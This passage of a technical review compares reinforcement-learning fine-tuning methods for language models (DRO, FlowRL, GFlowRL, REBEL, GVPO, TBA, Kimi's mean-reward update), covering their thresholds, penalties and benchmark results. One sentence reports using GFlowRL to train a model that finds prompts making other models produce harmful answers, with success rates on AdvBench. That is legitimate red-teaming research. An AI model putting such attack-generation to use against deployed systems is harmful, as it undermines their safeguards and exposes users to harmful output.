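where log Z_φ(x) is a trained quantity. If the loss is zero for every response, π_θ equals R/Z. With the score R = π_ref exp(r/β), the expression in the bracket is −δ/β, where V(x) = β log Z_φ(x). Trajectory balance is therefore DRO's loss up to a constant factor. The two methods differ in where the responses come from, since DRO uses a stored dataset and FlowRL samples responses during training.

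### FlowRL's target distribution

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning. They present the method as an alternative to maximising reward, which they say tends to settle on one dominant way of solving a problem. Their initial target is exp(r/β)/Z(x), which has no reference policy and corresponds to a uniform one. They then multiply by π_ref:

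π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r̂(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

In this formula, r̂ is a standardised reward and β is 1/15 (Zhu and colleagues write β for the inverse, 15). Apart from the standardisation, the formula is the usual optimum of the KL-regularised objective. "Matching the reward distribution" thus distinguishes FlowRL from methods with little or no KL penalty, but not from KL-regularised training in general.

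Standardisation changes the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt. The method samples eight responses, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. If four of the eight are correct, the standardised rewards for success and failure differ by 2.0. If only one is correct, they differ by 3.0, so the same β allows a larger change on that prompt. The standardised rewards also shift as the policy improves, so the target changes during training.

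A further change alters the target much more. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and for responses of up to 8,000 tokens Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients exploded. They divide the log probabilities by the length |y|, which gives the final loss

L = w ( log Z_φ(x) + (1/|y|) log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r̂(x,y)/β )²

The weight w is the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that wrote the response, clipped to stay near 1. Setting the bracket to zero gives

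π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( |y| ( r̂(x,y)/β − log Z_φ(x) ) )

A response still gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds the prompt's threshold, here β log Z_φ(x), but the size of the change now grows with the response's length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, one unit of standardised reward changes the log probability by 15,000 instead of 15. If all responses had this length, the target would be the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1/15,000. That policy puts almost all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, in proportion to their reference probabilities. A few hundred training steps end far from this target, so early stopping probably explains much of the variety in FlowRL's answers.

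### FlowRL's design and results

The network for log Z_φ has three layers and starts from random weights. Its input is the average of the language model's internal vectors for the prompt. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, comparing FlowRL with PPO and with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 35.6 per cent for FlowRL, 32.5 for GRPO and 32.0 for PPO. At 32 billion, it was 48.4 per cent for FlowRL, 38.3 for GRPO and 43.3 for PPO. The abstract's gains of "10.0%" over GRPO and "5.1%" over PPO are the differences in percentage points at 32 billion.

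FlowRL did not lead on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model scored 54.5 per cent, about 9 points below PPO and 10 below GRPO. On code, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL had a Codeforces rating of 1,549, compared with 1,403 for PPO and 1,314 for GRPO. When GPT-4o-mini judged the variety of the solutions, it gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score.

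Removing the importance weight w lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.6 to 26.7 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also varied β, but they did not test FlowRL without a learned log Z. Their theory suggests that removing it would change little. They prove that, for responses from the current policy, trajectory balance has the same expected gradient as the KL divergence from the policy to its target, up to a factor of 2. Any function of the prompt drops out of that gradient, as in other on-policy training. Dividing by length makes the cancellation inexact, and a log Z_φ that is too high then favours longer responses.

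### GFlowRL's diagnosis

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on FlowRL, ran the missing test in *GFlowRL*. They argue that the two networks learn on incompatible timescales. The policy starts from an extensively trained model and needs only small changes, whereas the network for log Z starts from random weights and must learn a complicated function in a few hundred updates. For much of that time, they say, its output is effectively a random function of the prompt.

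To check this, they replaced log Z_φ(x) with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the trained network's outputs. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 36.2 per cent. In a synthetic test with three clusters in 100 dimensions, FlowRL produced nearly identical, almost uniform samples after 500 steps with and without a learned log Z.

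FlowRL's standardised rewards largely explain the result. They average zero within every group of responses, so the best value of log Z_φ for the current policy is close to zero on every prompt, and the network has almost nothing to learn. The noise is also small compared with the reward term, which has a standard deviation of 15 within each group. The test therefore shows that this network was of little use in this loss at 7 billion parameters, but it is weaker evidence about learned thresholds in general. At 32 billion parameters, the random version scored 44.7 per cent and the learned one 48.4. The paper gives no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs, so the difference at either size could be partly chance.

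The other evidence is about stability. In a public log of a FlowRL run, the gradient's size exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps, while GFlowRL's never exceeded 6.2. Liu and colleagues attribute the spikes to the learned log Z. They do not report gradient sizes for the version with random values, which would have separated the network's effect from that of the rest of FlowRL's loss. Their settings for all three methods cap the gradient's size at 1. If the logged run had the same cap, a spike could have pointed an update in the wrong direction but could not have made it huge.

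### What replaces the network

GFlowRL computes its baseline from the responses that training has already sampled. For G responses from the policy π_old, it uses

ẑ(x) = (1/G) Σ_i [ r(x,y_i)/β − log ( π_old(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) ) ]

and treats the result as a constant. Liu and colleagues describe ẑ as a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z(x). Its expected value is log Z(x) − KL(π_old‖π*), so it is too low until the policy is optimal. Multiplied by β, ẑ is an estimate of V^π(x), the same average that DRO's value network learns, for responses from the policy itself. GFlowRL thus keeps the quantity and removes only the network that predicts it.

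The method also clips the residuals, with different limits for positive and negative values. The table gives average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2 | 44.7 |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0 | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 |

Clipping accounts for 3.9 of the 5.3 points that GFlowRL gains over FlowRL at 7 billion parameters. The remaining 1.4 points cannot all come from the new baseline, because the experiments differ in other ways. The FlowRL scores are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, so they appear to come from the earlier runs, which sampled 8 responses per prompt, while GFlowRL sampled 16. The two papers also list different sampling settings for evaluation.

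The clipping may make the exact baseline less important. The paper lists clip limits of 0.2 and 0.28. If these apply to the residuals, then with rewards of 0 and 1 and GFlowRL's β of 1/8, almost every residual in a group with mixed results would exceed them. The update would then depend mainly on whether a reward is above or below the baseline, which would be the same for any baseline between the two rewards. This would fit the finding that accuracy after 100 steps stayed between 36.4 and 38.2 per cent as 1/β ranged from 1 to 15.

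The strongest evidence for GFlowRL comes from cases where FlowRL failed to train. In one, a model was trained to find prompts that make other models produce harmful answers. GFlowRL's attacks succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on the AdvBench test, compared with 80.1 for the best earlier method. FlowRL also failed on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GFlowRL trained both. At 30 billion parameters it raised average mathematics accuracy from 74.5 to 78.3 per cent, compared with 75.8 for GRPO, and at 235 billion from 81.3 to 83.4, compared with 82.4 for GRPO. These results show that the full GFlowRL recipe is more stable than FlowRL, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether clipping alone would have stabilised training with the learned log Z.

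### Whether the criticism applies to DRO

DRO has the same loss as FlowRL and also trains a second network, so its V could lag behind the policy in the same way. An error in V would do more damage in DRO, because its responses are off-policy, while FlowRL's come from a recent version of the policy.

DRO's value network also has more to learn, because Richemond and colleagues standardise rewards over the whole dataset, which leaves the average reward different between prompts. They also trained it for longer, for 20,000 to 40,000 steps instead of a few hundred. The gain of 4.5 points from a separate V for each prompt suggests that the network learned something useful. When they varied its learning rate by a factor of 50, the win rate against the starting model rose only from 76.8 to 79.1 per cent. Faster learning helped, which is consistent with a small lag, but the learning rate should have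 made a larger difference if V were mostly noise. They did not try replacing V with random values.

GFlowRL's remedy does not work for most of the data DRO is meant for. With one stored response per prompt, the average would equal that response's own value, so the residual would always be zero. A network that generalises across prompts can still supply a threshold. The case against a learned threshold is therefore strongest when training can sample several responses to each prompt. For single stored responses, the small DRO experiments support learning V, but they do not show whether this would remain stable with larger models and responses thousands of tokens long.

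## REBEL, GVPO and related methods cancel the threshold within a group of responses

If a dataset contains several scored responses to the same prompt, a short calculation can replace DRO's value network. REBEL (April 2024), Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA, March 2025) and Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO, April 2025) all train the policy to give every response to a prompt the same residual. V*(x) cancels from the differences between residuals, as it does in DPO. Unlike DPO, these methods use numerical rewards, so the loss depends on how much better one response is than another, not only on which is better.

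### The best threshold for a group

Take K responses to one prompt, and write the penalised reward of response i as

s_i = r(x,y_i) − β log ( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) )

The residual is then s_i − V(x). For a fixed policy, the mean squared residual of the group is smallest when V(x) is the group mean, s̄ = (1/K) Σ_i s_i. Substituting this value leaves

min_V (1/K) Σ_i ( s_i − V )² = (1/K) Σ_i ( s_i − s̄ )²

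which is the variance of the penalised rewards within the group. The loss no longer contains V(x), and adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change it.

With two responses, each s_i lies half their difference away from the mean. In terms of the implicit reward r̂, the variance is

¼ [ ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) − ( r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ) ]²

The loss for a pair is therefore the squared error between the reward difference and the implicit-reward difference, up to a constant factor. For a larger group, the variance is the sum of (s_i − s_j)² over all pairs, divided by K², so minimising it means comparing every response with every other.

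The gradient of the group variance is

−(2β/K) Σ_i ( s_i − s̄ ) ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i|x)

The mean s̄ also depends on θ, but an implementation can treat it as a constant without changing the gradient, because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

### How the baseline moves during training

When training starts at the reference policy, all implicit rewards are initially zero, so s̄ is the group's mean reward. At the optimum, every penalised reward equals V*(x), so s̄ equals V*(x) for any group of responses.

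The table shows both ends for a group containing one each of A, B and C from the three-response example, with β = 1. The middle row is the policy from the first section that overshot the optimum.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | s_A | s_B | s_C | Group mean | Group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 (reference) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.150, 0.250, 0.600 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
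| 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 (optimum) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |

At the start, the group mean depends heavily on the sample. Groups drawn from the reference policy average 0.70, but a group of two As and one B has a mean of 0.33. At the optimum, even that group has a mean of 1.03. If the responses come from the current policy, the average of s̄ is the objective value J(π_θ), which cannot exceed V*(x). The baseline therefore approaches the threshold from below on average.

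An earlier table showed that fixing V at 0.7 distorts the policy when the data come from the reference. The group mean also starts at an average of 0.7 on those data, but it changes with the policy, and only the exact optimum gives zero variance in every group.

This holds only if the groups connect all the responses. If every group contains only A and B, the variance is zero for all three fitted policies in the DPO section's table, although their group means range from 0.50 to 2.58. A variance of zero therefore does not prove that the group mean equals V*(x).

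### REBEL fits the difference between two rewards

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, wanted a simpler alternative to PPO, without its value network and clipping. Their method works in rounds. In round t it samples two responses, y and y′, to each prompt and minimises

Σ [ β ( log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − log ( π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) ) − ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ) ]²

where π_t is the policy from the previous round. This is four times the group variance for K = 2, with π_t as the reference.

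If the fit is exact for every pair of responses, the new policy is the KL-regularised optimum relative to π_t. Because the reference changes each round, the effective penalty weight against the original model is β/T after T exact rounds, as with the staged training in the second section.

Exact fits are unrealistic for language models, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee about mean reward. Suppose that the average squared error is at most ε in each round, on pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. With a suitable β, at least one of the policies learned over T rounds then has a mean reward that falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

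O( √(1/T) + √(Cε) )

Here C is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability to μ's over all prompts and responses, where μ is the distribution that y′ is sampled from. If μ solves its hardest prompt 1 per cent of the time and the comparison policy is μ restricted to correct answers, C is 100. If the comparison policy can produce a response that μ never produces, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

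By default, y comes from π_t, while y′ can come from π_t or a stored dataset. Sampling one response from π_t ensures that the data cover the current policy. Without that coverage, the guarantee could depend on the number of possible responses.

The main experiment trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The KL divergence is measured from the SFT model at the start of training.

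| Method | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | KL | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 |

Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison, because it replaces REBEL's squared error with the DPO loss and reduces each reward difference to a label. The gaps of 7 to 8 points suggest that the size of the reward difference is useful information. REBEL's lead over PPO is less clear, because it also moved further from the SFT model. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1 per cent of comparisons, against published figures of 77.6 for PPO and 77.9 for RLOO, a policy-gradient method, with four responses per prompt. These differences are well within REBEL's standard deviation of 1.7 points.

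Another test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. One round of REBEL scored 48.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, and DPO trained on the same data scored 44.9. A second and third round of REBEL raised its score to about 50 but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a harder set of chat prompts, from 34.5 to 30. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The weaker effective penalty after several rounds may also have contributed.

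### GVPO uses weights that sum to zero

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, start from the gradient. Many training methods move the parameters along a weighted sum, Σ_i w_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i|x), and differ in their weights. If the weights for a prompt sum to zero, any term that is the same for all its responses drops out, including β log Z(x). GVPO uses

w_i = ( r_i − r̄ ) − ( r̂_i − mean of r̂ )

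where r_i and r̂_i are the reward and implicit reward of response i. This weight equals s_i − s̄. Apart from a factor of β, the resulting update is gradient descent on ½ Σ_i (s_i − s̄)², which is K/2 times the group variance.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss has a unique minimiser, π*, if the sampling distribution gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce. As with DRO, the minimiser is unique because the probabilities must sum to one. The method needs no importance weights, so it can reuse old responses even if nobody recorded their sampling probabilities. Language models give every response some probability, so the condition is easy to meet in theory. But it sets no minimum probability, and a response that appears once in a billion samples will not influence a real training run.

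DPO has a unique minimiser under the same coverage as GVPO if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, although Zhang and colleagues count uniqueness as an advantage of GVPO over DPO. With only a few fixed responses per prompt, neither method determines the common level. In practice, GVPO's protection comes from sampling new responses at every step. If the policy moved its probability to a poor response outside the earlier groups, it would soon produce that response and receive its low reward.

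GVPO also uses the previous step's policy as its reference, so the penalty against the initial policy weakens with each step, as in REBEL. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove this for exact steps in *GVPO++*. Their experiments used β = 0.1 and made ten passes over the training prompts. If each pass solved every prompt exactly and prompts did not affect one another, the final weight on that penalty would be 0.01. GVPO's exact optimum is therefore much less tied to the initial policy than its β suggests.

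In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five responses per problem. GVPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 35.0 to 52.0 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 46.7. GSPO, the best of the seven other methods in the 2026 comparison, reached 49.3.

A more careful comparison used ten random seeds and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GVPO beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, but by an average of only 1.2 points. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, GVPO scored 15.6 and GRPO scored 13.6, each with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The advantage is probably real, but the difference of 5.3 points on the larger model may overstate it.

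GVPO also beat DPO in a summarisation test with a fixed reference model. Both methods trained on responses written by the reference model and scored by a reward model. Human raters preferred GVPO's summaries 66 per cent of the time.

In an ablation without the implicit reward, the weight was r_i − r̄. Training diverged after about 10 per cent of the run, and the average score fell to 38.1.

The 2026 paper extends GVPO to distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's distribution. The reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference's, and β = 1. The partition function is then the sum of the teacher's probabilities, so Z(x) = 1 and the threshold is zero on every prompt. The exact solution therefore needs no cancellation, and subtracting the group mean only reduces noise.

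### TBA trains on a buffer of older responses

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA; Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loss to asynchronous training. On-policy methods usually have to stop training while they wait for new responses, which are slow to generate. In TBA, several "searcher" processors generate responses continuously and store them in a shared buffer, while one "trainer" processor draws from the buffer and updates the policy.

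They use trajectory balance, the loss behind FlowRL, but replace its learned log Z(x) with the group average s̄/β, so the loss is the variance of s within the group divided by β². GFlowRL later used the same kind of average. It is guaranteed to equal log Z(x) only when the policy is optimal.

The loss comes from *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020), which studied how to approximate complicated probability distributions. Bartoldson and colleagues rely on the known property that trajectory balance works with responses drawn from any distribution that gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

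The GSM8K test started from a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3 per cent of the problems. TBA raised this to 54.6 per cent, averaged over three runs, in 82 minutes on four processors. VinePPO, the only earlier method with comparable accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long. In a summarisation test with a 410-million-parameter model, TBA and PPO both had win rates of 86 per cent, compared with 85 for online DPO and 82 for RLOO. The speed comes mainly from generating and training at the same time, which the off-policy loss makes possible. The accuracy results show that the loss can perform about as well as established methods, but they do not isolate its effect.

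The experiments also show a limit on the use of older responses, which the theory does not predict. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the probability of choosing responses from the latest batch rather than the whole buffer. In the summarisation test, a probability of 0.6 gave a win rate of 80 per cent and 0.5 gave 82, but 0.4 gave only 67. GSM8K was more sensitive, and its main run used 0.95. Older responses satisfy the coverage condition, but they may include too few like those the current policy produces.

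### How GRPO and RLOO use group means

GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) also sample a group of responses and subtract an average reward. They use this average as a policy-gradient baseline, where an error affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, and neither method is designed to estimate V*(x).

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other K − 1 responses. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to language models, describes this average as an unbiased estimate of the expected return for the prompt. The average does not depend on the response being judged, so subtracting it keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that subtracting the full group mean and dividing the sum by K − 1 instead of K gives the same gradient estimate.

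If RLOO includes the KL penalty in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, its update on responses sampled from the current policy equals a gradient step on the group variance, up to a constant factor. Richter and colleagues derived this equivalence in their own setting. When the responses come from an earlier policy, RLOO's formula gives a biased policy gradient unless one adds importance weights, whereas the group variance still has its minimum at π*.

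GRPO averages the plain rewards and usually puts the KL penalty in a separate term of the loss. In the three-response example, its baseline for a policy at the optimum averages 1.35, the policy's mean reward, while V* is 1.03. The rewards of A, B and C differ from this baseline by −1.35, −0.35 and +0.65, so the reward term still pushes on the optimal policy, and the KL term has to balance it. With the group variance, every response's weight is zero at the optimum.

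GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave this step out because it does not follow from the exact solution, and they cite earlier evidence that it mixes a prompt's difficulty into the reward signal.

### What the cancellation costs

These methods need at least two scored responses per prompt, so, as with GFlowRL's average, they learn nothing from a dataset with only one, such as ordinary thumbs-up data.

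Even in a larger group, all the responses may have the same reward, in which case the group produces no update at the start of training. If the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and the reward is 0 or 1, this happens in 82 per cent of groups of two sampled responses, 59 per cent of groups of five and 12 per cent of groups of 20.

Small groups also make the baseline noisy. In the three-response example, the standard deviation of the group mean at the start is 0.55 for pairs and 0.17 for groups of 20. TBA used 20 responses per prompt for this reason, although that meant fewer prompts in each batch. In GVPO's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, larger groups improved the results. This noise does not bias the solution, unlike the error in a direct estimate of V*(x). For any K of at least 2, the group variance computed with K − 1 in the denominator equals, on average,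 the variance over the whole sampling distribution. GVPO's published code divides by K − 1.

The cancellation does not correct a faulty reward model either. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which builds on REBEL, treats the reward model as a noisy substitute for the annotators' reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the error if the model scores every response to a prompt 0.5 too high, but if it overrates only the long responses, the error remains in the differences and the policy learns to write longer answers.

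## Kimi's method puts the mean reward in place of the threshold

The group mean in GVPO and TBA includes the implicit rewards, so it moves towards V*(x) as the policy improves. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a simpler update for training a reasoning model that subtracts the plain mean of the sampled rewards. At small β this mean is far below the threshold. Even so, in the one published comparison, training was stable with the mean but unstable with a direct estimate of log Z.

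### The update and its justification

At the start of each round, the current model becomes both the sampling policy and the reference, written π_t here. It writes k solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The loss is the squared residual from the first section, with π_t as the reference:

L(θ) = E_{y∼π_t} [ ( r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) )² ]

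The Kimi Team first approximate β log Z(x) with the Monte Carlo estimate V̂(x) from the second section, then report that the mean of the sampled rewards, r̄, also works well in practice. Using r̄ gives DRO's policy gradient with r̄ in place of the learned V(x).

At the end of the round, the new model becomes the reference, and the team reset the optimiser because changing the reference changes the optimisation problem. As in REBEL and GVPO, the moving reference weakens the penalty for diverging from the original model.

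*Kimi k1.5* justifies the substitution only by noting that β log Z(x) approaches the mean reward as β goes to infinity. But a large β also makes the update small. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the threshold comes within 0.01 of the mean reward only when β is above about 2.7, and at that β the exact update raises the success rate to just 7 per cent.

### Targets that no policy can meet

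Now take the same problem with β = 0.05. From the formula for binary rewards, the exact threshold is 0.85, while the mean reward is 0.05. Each choice sets a target for the log ratio of every response:

| | Exact threshold | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value subtracted from the reward | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Target log ratio of a correct response | 3.0 | 19 |
| Target log ratio of a wrong response | −17.0 | −1 |
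| Sum of the probabilities if every response meets its target | 1 | 8.9 million |

Correct responses start with a total probability of 0.05, so they cannot all become more than 20 times as likely, which corresponds to a log ratio of 3.0. A log ratio of 19 would make each of them 180 million times as likely.

A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the fitted policy has to compromise. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out where the compromise lies, assuming unlimited samples and a network that can represent any distribution. Write h(y) for the ratio π(y|x)/π_t(y|x), and λ for the Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. The minimum of the loss then satisfies

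log h(y) + (λ/β²) h(y) = ( r(x,y) − r̄ ) / β

Replacing the threshold with the mean reward is a special case of training with a wrong threshold, so the second section's formula applies. The off-policy fit with V = 0.7 in that section's table is therefore the target of one round of Kimi's update on the three-response example.

Solving for h(y) requires the Lambert W function, where W(a) is the number w for which w e^w = a:

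log h(y) = ( r(x,y) − r̄ ) / β − W( (λ/β²) exp( ( r(x,y) − r̄ ) / β ) )

W increases with its argument, so it subtracts most from the targets of the responses with the highest rewards. In the example, it subtracts 16.3 from the target of 19 and 0.3 from the target of −1. Each correct response becomes 14.8 times as likely, each wrong one keeps 27 per cent of its probability, and the success rate rises from 5 to 74 per cent. The exact update would raise the success rate above 99.9999 per cent.

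The condition also shows that the ratio h(y) equals 1 when the reward is r̄ + λ/β. This value is the update's actual threshold, and responses with higher rewards gain probability. It is never below the mean reward, and an upper limit on λ that Xu and colleagues prove implies that it never exceeds V*(x). In the three-response example it is 0.91, while the exact threshold is 1.03, so response B, with a reward of 1, gains probability in that fit when it should lose it. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the probabilities change in the right direction but by the wrong amounts.

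### The hidden chi-squared penalty

In a web summary of their work, Xu, Lu and colleagues write that most discussions treat Kimi's method as a policy gradient with a KL penalty and a reference that moves from time to time. Their analysis finds a second penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_t) = E_{y∼π_t} [ ( h(y) − 1 )² ]

The policy that minimises the mean-reward loss also maximises

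E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_t) − (λ/(2β)) χ²(π‖π_t)

The two problems have the same solution because differentiating the KL term produces log h(y), and differentiating the chi-squared term adds a multiple of h(y).

β and the distribution of rewards determine the chi-squared weight λ/(2β), so it isn't set by hand. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate p and a small β, the weight is close to p(1 − p)/2. It stays close to that value as β goes to zero, so some restraint remains when the KL penalty has almost vanished.

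Xu and colleagues say that the effect is strongest when the mean reward is low. This is because the divergence grows when success is rare, even though the weight, p(1 − p)/2, is small. When few responses are correct, all the probability taken from the wrong ones goes to those few, so their ratios become very large, and the chi-squared divergence squares them. Moving all the probability to correct responses produces a divergence of (1 − p)/p, which is 19 at p = 0.05 but 0.25 at p = 0.8. Multiplying this by the weight gives a penalty of roughly (1 − p)²/2, which is almost half of the reward at stake when success is rare and close to zero when it is common.

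The table shows one ideal round at β = 0.05. The exact update would raise the success rate above 99.9999 per cent in every row.

| Success rate before | Exact threshold | Real threshold of Kimi's update | Factor on each wrong response | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 38% |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.017 | 98.6% |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.00005 | over 99.99% |

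When β is much smaller than the success rate p, the mean-reward update multiplies each wrong response's probability by about e^(−p/β), and the exact update multiplies it by about e^(−1/β)/p. Only the mean-reward update has p in the exponent, so it speeds up as the model improves. In theory the delay is short, because a second ideal round would raise the success rate from 74 per cent to above 99.9999 per cent.

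Expanding the square gives another description, which does not need a network that can represent every distribution. With half the squared residual as the loss,

loss with the mean = loss with the exact threshold + β ( V*(x) − r̄ ) KL(π_t‖π_θ) + constant

The gradient of the extra term is the gradient for imitating all the sampled responses, whether right or wrong. A threshold that is too low therefore keeps the policy close to the one that generated the data, and this effect grows with the error in the threshold.

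This agrees with a result in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* by Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026). They prove that, for off-policy updates with a KL penalty, π* can be a stationary point, where the expected update is zero, only if the update uses importance weights for whole responses or its baseline at π* equals V*(x). Kimi's update meets neither condition. At π* every penalised reward equals V*(x), so subtracting r̄ leaves the same positive weight on every sampled response, and the policy moves back towards π_t. Cao and colleagues also show that shifting the baseline by a constant can act as pessimism, which means distrusting options that the data cover poorly. Their guarantee for a constant shift does not automatically cover Kimi's method, because the gap between r̄ and V*(x) varies between prompts.

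### The same penalty in preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had already combined the two penalties on purpose. They were concerned with overoptimisation, where a policy trained on stored comparisons drifts to responses that the data cover poorly and that only seem good. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Their method, χPO, changes DPO by replacing each log ratio, log h, with h + log h, and it also clips the resulting differences. Under this rule, the optimal policy satisfies

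r(x,y) = β ( h(y) + log h(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

which is Kimi's condition with a different weight on h(y). The constant cancels between the two responses of a pair, as in DPO.

Adding h penalises large increases heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the largest possible ratio is on the order of 21 with both penalties, while the general limit with KL alone is e^20, or about 485 million. Xu and colleagues note that this comparison overstates the difference for binary rewards, where no method can raise the probability of all correct responses by more than a factor of 1/p. In that case, the two penalties differ mainly in how fast they remove wrong responses.

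Huang and colleagues prove that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They measure a policy's coverage by the average of h under that policy, which is the sum of π²/π_ref from the second section. Guarantees for methods such as DPO generally depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent.

Xu and colleagues describe Kimi's method as an online version of this idea. The penalties have the same form, but the guarantee applies to χPO's setting, which has a fixed reference, stored pairs and a chi-squared weight that the developer can tune. In Kimi's update, the rewards determine the weight, the reference changes every round, and the model keeps producing new responses that a program can check.

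### Sampling error in the two baselines

The exact update needs log Z(x), which is poorly estimated from 16 responses per problem. Xu and colleagues use leave-one-out baselines, as in RLOO, which are computed from the other responses in the group. Consider a wrong response when p and β are both 0.05. In 46 per cent of groups, the other 15 responses are also wrong, so the estimated threshold and the target log ratio are both 0. If one of the 15 is correct, the estimated threshold is 0.86 and the target is −17.3. With the mean reward, the targets in these two cases are 0 and −1.3. Across all possible groups, the target's standard deviation is 8.8 with the estimated log Z and 1.1 with the mean reward.

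For the only correct response in a group, the estimate of log Z is no better than the mean reward. All the other responses are wrong, so both baselines are 0 and both methods set a target of 20, far above the exact value of 3.

Xu and colleagues measure each method's errors against that method's own ideal solution. In this example, the mean squared error of the targets is about 134 with the estimated log Z and 15 with the mean. Most of the 15 comes from the impossible target for correct responses, and more samples would not reduce that part. But with enough data, the requirement that probabilities sum to one corrects for this target, and their refined analysis shows that the error vanishes as the sample grows. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the ideal one.

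The comparison reverses with larger groups, because a group with well over 1/p responses (1/p is 20 here) usually contains several correct ones, which makes the estimate of log Z accurate. The two methods' errors are measured against different targets, so a low error for the mean shows that training can reach the Lambert W solution reliably, but not that this solution is close to the KL-regularised optimum.

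### Experiments on mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested both on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every method except the on-policy run took 16 gradient steps on each batch of responses, so by the last step the responses came from a slightly older policy. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes and clips one length-adjusted importance weight for the whole response instead of one for each token.

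| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| 7B | GSPO | 15.52 | 11.98 | 13.75 |
| 7B | On-policy gradient | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| 7B | Mean reward, β = 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| 7B | Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| 7B | Mean reward, β = 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| 30B | GRPO | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
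| 30B | GSPO | 53.33 | 34.58 | 43.96 |
| 30B | Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| 30B | Mean reward, β = 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

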